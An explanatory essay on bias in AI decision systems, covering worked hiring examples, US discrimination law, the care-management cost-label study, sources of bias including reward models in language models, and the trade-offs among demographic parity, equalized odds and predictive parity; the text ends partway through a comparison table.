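# Bias in AI Decision Systems: Why It Returns, and Why the Standard of Fairness Changes

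## What bias in a decision system means

A decision system is software that scores or sorts people, or writes recommendations about them, using patterns learned from data. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to shortlist applicants, and courts consult them on whether an arrested person should wait for trial in jail. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) also lists immigration detention, child maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility.

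Worries about bias in such systems usually concern protected groups, meaning groups defined by a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. These worries predate the software. Psychometricians, who study tests of ability, have examined the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. The current debate took off in 2016, when the news site ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that ProPublica found the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate that it did white defendants, even though COMPAS does not take race as an input.

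Whether that makes COMPAS biased depends on what "biased" means, and people who argue about it often use the word differently. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on bias, describes AI researchers and scholars of AI's social effects talking past one another, sometimes bitterly.

### The parts of a decision system

Developers train a decision system on past cases. An employer that wants to automate its first screening of applicants might collect the records of people it hired over the last ten years. Each record contains features, which are facts available at the time of the hiring decision, such as qualifications, years of experience and the words in a résumé. It also contains a label, which is the outcome that developers train the system to predict, such as a manager's rating or whether the person stayed for a year.

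Training searches for the combination of features that best predicts the label in those past cases. The resulting formula then gives each new applicant a score, often between 0 and 1. Only applicants who score at or above a set threshold get an interview.

People make choices at every one of these steps, and the choice of label is probably the easiest to overlook. An employer cares about suitability but has only ratings on file. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a college that reduces the goals of higher education to the future grades of the students it admits. People also choose the threshold. Raising it lets fewer people through without changing anyone's score, so where to set it depends on how many interviews the employer can hold and how bad it thinks a wrongful rejection is. People also choose which options the tool includes. A court that worries about missed hearings could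 send text reminders or pay for transport, but a tool designed around "release or detain" leaves those options out.

A score also describes many people at once. If a tool gives a set of defendants a score of 0.7 and seven in ten of them reoffend, the score was accurate, regardless of what any one of them did. Tests of these systems therefore rely on counts rather than individual cases.

An employer can also give the résumés to a general-purpose language model with written instructions, instead of using its own past cases. The system still uses a rating and a cutoff, but the patterns come from the text the developer trained the model on, and the rating may not be based on any recorded hiring outcomes.

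### A worked example

Take an employer with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group 500 applicants are suitable for the job, so the base rate (the share for whom the predicted outcome is true) is 50% in both. The tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones, again in both groups. A "positive" is a person the tool selects, and it is "true" if the person is in fact suitable. The counts for A and for B are identical:

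| Each group | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Rejected | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group that the tool selects | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| True positive rate: share of suitable applicants that the tool selects | 400 ÷ 500 | 80% |
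| False positive rate: share of unsuitable applicants that the tool selects | 100 ÷ 500 | 20% |
| Precision: share of selected applicants who are suitable | 400 ÷ 500 | 80% |

The false positive rate divides the 100 false positives by the number of unsuitable applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it with a different denominator, everyone the tool selects, which gives the share of selections that are wrong, or 100% minus precision. The two denominators are easy to confuse. Both calculations give 20% here, but only because the example has as many true positives as true negatives.

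The example also assumes that the employer knows which of the applicants it rejected were suitable. Real employers do not know this, just as lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Three senses of "bias"

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the most useful general definition of bias, which is deviation from a standard. The same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, so a complaint of bias is incomplete without a stated standard. The three standards that matter most for decision systems are accuracy, equality of results between groups, and right treatment of the people concerned.

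**Statistical error.** In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. The tool in the example is wrong about 200 people in each group, but it wrongly selects as many as it wrongly rejects, so the number it selects, 500, matches the number who are suitable. Now suppose a software fault raises everybody's score a little, and the tool selects 90% of suitable and 40% of unsuitable applicants. It then selects 450 + 200 = 650 people from each group. This is statistical bias and plainly a defect, but it affects groups A and B equally, so nobody is worse off for belonging to either.

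*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which the preference is independent of the candidate's quality. The error depends on the applicant's choice of writing software rather than on any protected trait. It would leave results equal between groups if members of each used the favoured models equally often, but an employer would have to check whether they do.

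**Unequal results.** Danks and London note that women made up 97% of US speech and language pathologists. Software that searched a list of all the workers in a city for qualified pathologists of this kind, and made no mistakes, would select a far larger share of the women than of the men. The results would be unequal even though the software passed over nobody because of their sex. The imbalance may still reflect an earlier problem in who trains for the profession and why. Danks and London argue that determining whether it does requires a moral standard and more facts than the count alone.

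Lending is a harder case. Black Americans have on average less income and wealth than white Americans, so a bank that scores applicants on accurate financial data may score Black applicants lower on average. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, meaning that the data accurately record an objectionable state of the world. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a bank acting on such data carries an earlier injustice forward, and so has a moral reason not to act on the data even though they are accurate. Other reasons can outweigh this one. Defining bias as statistical error would exclude this case, which is a good reason not to define it that way.

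**Wrongful treatment.** Suppose the employer in the original example, where the scores are accurate and the tables identical, has two equally good branches. Because of their race, the tool sends every selected applicant from group A to one branch and every selected applicant from group B to the other. The rates in the tables stay the same because they count who got a job, not where. The tool still wrongs these applicants by sorting them by race and closing one branch to each of them.

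The US Supreme Court has taken up a dispute with a similar structure over school admissions. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, allege that the admissions policy of four selective middle schools aims to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American ones. A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). In the terms used here, they will decide whether a legal claim of wrongful treatment can succeed without unequal results.

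Another example is an applicant who does badly on an automated assessment because of a disability and loses a job they could have done. US lawyers call this "screen out". Schwartz and colleagues warn that closing the gap between groups will not necessarily prevent it, because the complaint concerns one person.

The three standards can also conflict. Danks and London imagine a healthcare allocation system whose developers think the present distribution of care is unjust. The developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want. The system would then be statistically biased in order to be morally unbiased.

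### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group disproportionately. Both appear in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces.

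Paired tests can expose the first kind. Researchers submit comparable applications that signal different races and compare the responses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as résumé screeners in this way, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. These gaps are small, but a gap in either direction means that the racial signal changed the response.

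The second kind goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out the case. The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in the job, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, and in 1991 Congress amended Title VII to set out how such claims work:

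1. The complaining party shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A gap in selection rates is therefore only the first step in a discrimination claim. Employment practitioners call the gap "adverse impact" when it is substantial and statistically significant. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination.

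An employer can commit disparate treatment by trying to remove a disparate impact. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to be liable for disparate impact.

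Building on *Ricci*, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so liability for results alone pushes employers to watch their racial totals and base decisions on them. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, that disparate impact should count only where it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that employers need only show a rational business purpose. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and points out that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

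The employer in *Ricci* did face the pressure that the Office of Legal Counsel describes, but the court penalised it for giving in. Burrows's point seems stronger for software, because intent is a poor test for a pattern that nobody chose, and an unexplained pattern with some link to performance would probably pass a test of mere rationality. In practice, less has changed for employers than the opinion might suggest. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. Federal enforcement has changed more. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact discrimination cases.

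### Why one correction may not last

The matching tables for groups A and B show one tool's decisions on one batch of applicants. An employer that worked to make them match may still have more to do, for two reasons.

The people a system assesses, and the conditions around them, can change. Next year's applicants may come from different schools, apply in a slump instead of a boom, or write their applications with new software, and the share who are suitable may change in one group but not in the other. The system still applies the old formula and threshold. Its measured fairness can therefore change after release even though the system itself has not, which is called fairness drift.

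The standard people use to judge the system can also change. A legislature or court can change the legal rule, and a society's or profession's moral standard can shift without any new law. The employer may then have to compare older applicants with younger ones for the first time, or give up a feature the tool depends on. The tool could fail to meet either requirement even if the tables for A and B still matched exactly.

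## Finding where the bias comes from

Two systems can show the same gap between groups for different reasons, so a repair that closes the gap in one may do nothing in the other. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two colleagues who each find that a model performs poorly for women. The first colleague's model detects heart attacks but misses more of them in women than in men. She retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves because it had lacked examples. The second colleague's model selects lab technicians and seldom picks women. He also adds more records of women, but the model behaves as before because it learned from human ratings that undervalued women, and the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

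Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of bias, from the history behind the data to the use of the finished system. Schwartz and colleagues sort biases into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary procedures of institutions, which can favour some groups without anybody intending it. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative data or a model that fits badly. Human bias comes from systematic errors in people's judgement. One system can have several of these biases at once. The two schemes fit together roughly as follows:

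| What goes wrong | Term in Suresh and Guttag | Kind in Schwartz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The data accurately record an unequal past | Historical bias | Systemic |
| The data leave a group out or cover it thinly | Representation bias | Statistical |
| A label or feature measures the wrong thing | Measurement bias | Statistical, often with a systemic or human cause |
| One model serves groups that differ | Aggregation bias | Statistical |
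| The training method gives up accuracy on small groups | Learning bias | Statistical |
| The test data hide the fault | Evaluation bias | Statistical |
| People misuse the output | Deployment bias | Human |

### An unequal past, recorded accurately

Accurate data can still produce a harmful system, as the bank example showed. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, reports that Google nevertheless changed its results to show more women. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) cites research on US mortgages in which Black and Latino borrowers paid 5.4 to 7.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than white borrowers with comparable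 credit risk. A pricing model trained on those loans could learn to add the same surcharge.

No single statistic shows that a gap between groups reflects the world the data describe. An investigator reaches that conclusion partly by elimination. It is probably correct if the gap remains when the data cover each group well, the model is equally accurate for each, and an independent measurement agrees with the label. The investigator also has to know how the institution treated each group in the past, which the dataset seldom records. Whether the system should reproduce the gap is then a moral question.

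### Missing and thinly covered groups

A model tends to do worst on the kinds of people least represented in its training data. Developers may have collected data in one place and used the model in another, such as training it on data from Boston and using it in Indianapolis. Their sample may also be skewed, as when a hospital has test results only for patients who seemed ill enough to test. Even a sample that matches the population can include few people from a small group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant.

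ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train image-recognition models, shows the effect of a lopsided sample. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were significantly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in photographs from countries such as Pakistan or India.

Ahmad and colleagues measure underrepresentation with a selection ratio, which divides a group's share of the training data by its share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and 4% of the data, its ratio is 0.4. The ratio would miss the pregnant patients, because their share of the data is correct even though their numbers are small. A better check is to add records from the group in stages and retrain the model each time. If the group's errors keep falling, too little data was at least part of the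 cause. If the errors level off and a gap remains, that gap has another cause.

An investigator should make sure that the gap is real before looking for its cause. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard fairness measures often flag noise as violations in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

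Many institutions use a substitute for what they want to measure, as the employer did by using ratings in place of suitability. Courts record arrests because they cannot observe every crime, and hospitals record diagnoses because they cannot observe every illness. Random errors in such labels tend to average out, but errors that fall more heavily on one group do not. If police patrol a neighbourhood more closely, its residents' arrest records overstate their offending relative to everyone else's. If doctors more often miss a condition in women, diagnoses understate how many women have it.

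Suppose the employer in the worked example has data on earlier recruits who, like its applicants, included 500 suitable people out of 1,000 in each group. Managers gave a good rating to all 500 suitable people from A, to only 300 of the 500 from B, and to nobody else. The records therefore show a base rate of 50% for A and 30% for B. Ten times as many records from the same managers would still show 50% and 30%.

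Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a faulty label, because they compare the system's predictions with that same label. Detecting the fault requires a second measure of what the owner cares about that does not share the fault, such as a work sample instead of a manager's rating. If people from different groups have the same score but differ on the second measure, that is a sign of a faulty label.

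### The care-management study

The best-documented case comes from US health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial system that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that tools like this score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

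The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the system's scores and inputs, along with data on the patients' later health and costs. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The system used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

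At the 97th percentile of the system's score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Yet the system predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

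The bias came from using the cost of care as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care, so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how much care Black patients needed. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of the health system.

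They measured the effect in two ways, which are easy to confuse:

- **A simulation of equal sickness.** They took white patients just above the 97th percentile and replaced them with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.
- **A change of label.** They trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and compared the riskiest 3% of patients under each. The Black share was 14.1% when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

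The rise to 46.5% comes from the simulation, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have and swapped patients by race, whereas the new models had to predict illness without knowing race. A hospital that only changes the label should expect a result closer to that of the new models. That is still a large effect, and it sacrificed fairly little by the old standard, since the group chosen for chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the group chosen for cost.

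Ragnedda and Ruiu rightly want an audit to record who chose the objective and why the chosen measure represents it. An auditor who asked these questions here would have had to compare cost with illness.

### Proxies, and why deleting the protected trait fails

Deleting race or sex from the data is not enough to stop a system from using it, as the care-management system shows. The employer's records, with good ratings for 50% of A and 30% of B, can illustrate why. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 people from A live in the North of the city, that 800 of the 1,000 from B live in the South, and that suitability and ratings within each group do not depend on district.

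If the model can see only which group a person belongs to, it predicts a 50% chance of a good rating for A and 30% for B. An employer that invites everyone with a predicted chance of at least 40% invites all of A and none of B. Now the employer deletes the group and gives the model only the district:

| District | From A | From B | Good ratings | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 400 + 60 = 460 | 46% |
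| South | 200 | 800 | 100 + 240 = 340 | 34% |

The employer now invites everyone from the North, which is 80% of A and 20% of B. Deleting the trait has reduced the gap from 100 percentage points to 60. It has also excluded the 200 people from A who live in the South, 100 of whom are suitable.

District is a proxy here, a variable that carries information about a protected trait without recording the trait itself. It is unrelated to suitability, since half the people in each district are suitable. It predicts ratings only because it predicts group and group B's ratings are too low. With accurate labels, the model would predict a 50% chance of suitability in both districts.

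The employer could delete district as well, but real data contain many proxies, and deleting them all could leave nothing to predict with. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that a person's address often predicts race and that vocabulary can reveal upbringing or gender. Some proxies are also relevant to the decision. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of previous offences, which a parole board has reason to consider but which also reflect biased policing.

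An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict the protected trait from the remaining features. In the example, guessing A for everyone in the North and B for everyone in the South would be right 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. This shows that the information is available, but not that the system uses it. Ferrara describes a stricter check. For each decision, the auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to the score, then trains a second model to predict the trait from those contributions alone. If the second model beats chance, the features contribute to scores differently across groups. This can happen even when selection rates are equal, because one feature may raise a group's scores while another lowers them.

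A positive result does not prove wrongdoing, because this check would also detect a relevant qualification that is more common in one group. The auditor then has to ask whether people with the same relevant qualifications still get different scores.

### One model for different groups

Even when the data are plentiful and the labels are accurate, the same feature sometimes means different things in different groups. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex. A single model that predicts complications from HbA1c may fit no group well, or only the largest. Researchers who studied the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago found the same problem in language. People from the community explained that some phrases that general-purpose software might classify as aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper.

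A model may make more mistakes on one group because it has too little data on that group, or because the features relate to the outcome differently for that group. To tell these causes apart, a developer can train a separate model on the group and compare it with the shared model. If the separate model does better despite having fewer records, the groups probably differ in how the features relate to the outcome. Deleting the protected trait makes this problem harder to fix, because the model can no longer adjust for the difference. An employer in the United States has less freedom to fix it than a hospital, because Title VII bans different cutoffs for different groups.

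The training method can also widen a gap between groups. Developers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or train it with privacy protections that limit the influence of any single record. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which both changes reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups, because a model with limited capacity keeps the most frequent patterns. A developer can test for this by changing only the method and keeping the data the same. If the full-sized model has a smaller gap than the compressed one, compression caused the difference.

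### Test data with the same faults

Faulty test data can hide a gap in accuracy between groups, though they don't cause it. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, two standard collections of photographs for testing facial analysis. Suppose a system made errors on 30% of the dark-skinned women in IJB-A and on 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate would be about 2.3%, so it would look nearly 98% accurate to a buyer. Commercial systems did perform much worse on dark-skinned women, and researchers discovered this only by testing accuracy for that group separately.

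Reporting results by group exposes this kind of fault but not a faulty label. Developers usually test a system on part of the data they collected for training, so any fault in the training labels is also in the test labels. The care-management system would have passed such a test for both races. The Society of Actuaries, an outside evaluator, also judged accuracy by how well systems predicted cost when it compared ten of the most widely used systems of this kind, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. An independent test needs different evaluators and labels that come from a different process.

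### People who over-trust or ignore the output

A system that treats groups equally can still lead to unequal decisions, because people act on its output. Schwartz and colleagues describe two habits that matter here. Automation complacency is relying on a system too readily and missing its mistakes. Selective adherence is following its advice when it fits what one already believes and overriding it otherwise. They add that knowing about these habits is not enough to control them. People also use systems for purposes nobody tested. For example, courts have used tools that predict reoffending to help decide how long sentences should be, which is a different question from whether someone will reoffend.

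Recording the system's recommendation and the final decision separately makes it possible to detect bias that enters between them. Suppose an employer's tool recommends 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, and managers turn down 5% of those from A and 20% of those from B. They hire 475 people from A and 400 from B. The tool recommended the same number from each group, so the difference arose from the managers' decisions.

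People can also fail to correct a biased system, even though that is often why they are involved. In the care-management study, doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. If the programme had kept its enrolment rate at each score level but chosen patients at random, the share would have been 18.3%, close enough that chance could explain the difference. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level, the share would have been 26.9%.

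### How bias enters language models

Most of these sources have a counterpart in language models. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and the text contains its writers' associations. Word embeddings, an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers, clearly picked up these associations, placing "nurse" closer to words for women and "engineer" closer to words for men. Embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflected the biases of that decade.

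Developers then tune the model using human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and score each answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A rater's choice is a label, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a manager's rating.

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so training it on ratings does not erase what it learned from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same ratings, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model rated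 versions of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced this difference to the pretrained models and, in their own training runs, found it hard to remove with more ratings. The study looked at values rather than protected groups, but bias against a group could plausibly persist in the same way.

Raters may also be unrepresentative of the people who use the model, and developers publish little about who the raters are. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The study used software to translate existing prompts and answers into this variety, then compared the models' choices with the original preferences. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 also gave the translated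 answers lower scores than the originals. Awkward machine translation may explain part of this gap, because on pairs of texts that people had written or translated, only six models scored mainstream English higher and nine scored African American Language significantly higher.

Other studies have found that reward models can respond directly to identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that adds a phrase such as "I am a woman" to an answer and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. A reward model can also exaggerate a superficial pattern in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored a set of superficial features that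 people slightly disliked, with an average correlation of +0.36 for the models' preferences and −0.12 for people's.

The clearest evidence that tuning itself can widen a gap comes from Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They first trained a small pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person, so that it started with little difference by race or gender. They then tuned it with a standard reward model on pairs of prompts that differed only in one of those traits. The answers became more helpful, but the differences grew, both in written advice and on a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Part of the cause was the reward model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. Four modified training methods slowed the growth of the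 differences, but none prevented it.

Tuning does not always push in that direction. In the résumé tests described earlier, the preference for white applicants disappeared or reversed in later models, perhaps because developers had tuned them against it. A developer can locate the source by running the same paired prompts after each stage of training. An employer that rents a model can test only the finished version, so it can detect a gap but usually cannot tell whether the training text or the ratings caused it.

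### Why retraining often leaves the bias in place

Retraining on new records can fix a shortage of data on a group if the new records include more of that group. It helps much less with bias from past inequality or faulty labels, because the new records come from the same institutions. Unless access to care changes, next year's insurance claims will again show less spending on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The managers who underrated group B will also rate the next recruits. A factory that monitors one site more closely will again record more errors there, and may then monitor it even more closely. Test data from the same records won't reveal the bias because it has the same bias. Language models have the same problem when developers reuse the same pool of raters or the same pretrained model.

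The manufacturer of the care-management system repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to change only the label, from future cost to a mix of cost and health, while keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

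## Choosing a measure of fairness

Knowing where a bias comes from does not settle which results should be equal. When two groups have different base rates, equalising one of the rates in the worked example usually makes another unequal, so someone has to decide which matters most. Most of the debate concerns three measures: demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

In the formulas below, P(X | Y) means the share of Y for whom X is true. "Suitable" stands for whatever outcome the system predicts, including unwelcome ones such as reoffending.

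### Demographic parity

Demographic parity means that the system selects the same share of each group:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) spell out the moral idea that each group, on average, equally deserves selection, regardless of the label.

The best argument for demographic parity is that its formula does not use the label. A tool that perfectly predicted the ratings of the managers who undervalued group B would pass any test that treated those ratings as the truth. Comparing its selection rates, 50% for A and 30% for B, would reveal the gap. Weerts and colleagues think demographic parity is justifiable in such a case if we assume that the groups are equally suitable. They extend this to groups with equal potential when injustice has kept one of them from developing it, as long as selection benefits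 everyone selected.

The main objection to demographic parity is that equal selection rates can hide careless or unequal treatment. Suppose an employer chooses 500 people from A with the tool and 500 from B at random. If half the people in each group are suitable, the employer gets 400 suitable people from A and about 250 from B, yet still satisfies demographic parity. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that this can happen without ill intent when a developer has little data on one group. They also object that if base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a tool that makes no mistakes.

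Demographic parity can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Weerts and colleagues imagine a group with a higher risk of a deadly disease because its members live where nutritious food is hard to get. Equal selection rates across groups would mean diagnosing fewer of them and withholding preventive treatment. Demographic parity therefore suits decisions like shortlisting for interviews, where every reasonably qualified applicant gains from selection and the employer has reason to doubt its own ratings.

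### Equalized odds

Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(selected | suitable, A) = P(selected | suitable, B)

P(selected | unsuitable, A) = P(selected | unsuitable, B)

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only the first line. In lending, it means people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of their group.

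Under this measure, people with the same outcome should have the same chance of selection. A tool that makes no mistakes always meets this standard, so better prediction and fairness do not conflict as they can under demographic parity. A tool that works well only for the majority does not meet it. Hardt and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the organisation, which can respond by collecting better data.

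Error rates matter most when selection is a burden. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone a tool marks as high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then:

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

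If defendants rated high risk serve 12 months and all others serve none, and the false positive rates are 40% in one group and 20% in another, then people in the first group who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.4 months more than such people in the second.

The main weakness of equalized odds is that it takes outcomes as given. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) gives the example of a bank that lends only to the wealthy because they are the most likely to repay. Its decisions could be highly accurate, yet people from poor families would never get the loan that might have let them start a business. A faulty label causes a similar problem, because equalized odds groups people by that label. The measure is a good choice for screening for a disease when the treatment has severe side effects and doctors can later establish who was ill. In that case, both kinds of error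 do serious harm and the label is fairly reliable.

### Predictive parity

Predictive parity means equal precision:

P(suitable | selected, A) = P(suitable | selected, B)

Predictive parity means that selection should be equally strong evidence about a person from either group. Calibration applies the same idea to every score instead of a single cutoff. For example, seven in ten people who score 0.7 should have the outcome in each group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the selected people in one group score just above the cutoff and those in the other score much higher, precision will differ between the groups.

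*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason to want calibration. If the same score means different things for two groups, anyone who uses it has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had this fault when used for men and women. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

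But precision concerns only the people a tool selects. If a tool picks 50 people from group B and 40 of them are suitable, its precision is 80%. This matches group A's precision in the worked example, even though the tool has rejected 460 of B's 500 suitable applicants. Predictive parity is most useful when a person has to interpret the output, as a doctor does with a test result, and much less useful for preventing exclusion.

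### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova derives the conflict from how the rates depend on one another. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

1. The group has p × N suitable people, so the number of true positives is TPR × p × N.
2. Precision is the share of selections that are correct. There are therefore (1 − precision) / precision false positives for every true positive. At a precision of 0.8, that is one for every four.
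3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N unsuitable people gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If precision and TPR are both 0.8 for each group, group A, with a base rate of 0.5, has an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Group B, with a base rate of 0.3, has an FPR of 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. An unsuitable person from A is more than twice as likely to be a false positive as an unsuitable person from B, although the tool is equally precise for both groups and finds the same share of suitable people in each.

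The employer can close that gap only by opening another. The table compares A's results with three ways of treating 1,000 applicants from B, 300 of whom are suitable. All three ways keep the true positive rate at 80%.

| | Selected | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| B, with A's precision | 300 | 30% | 8.6% | 80% |
| B, with equalized odds | 380 | 38% | 20% | 63% |
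| B, with A's selection rate | 500 | 50% | 37% | 48% |

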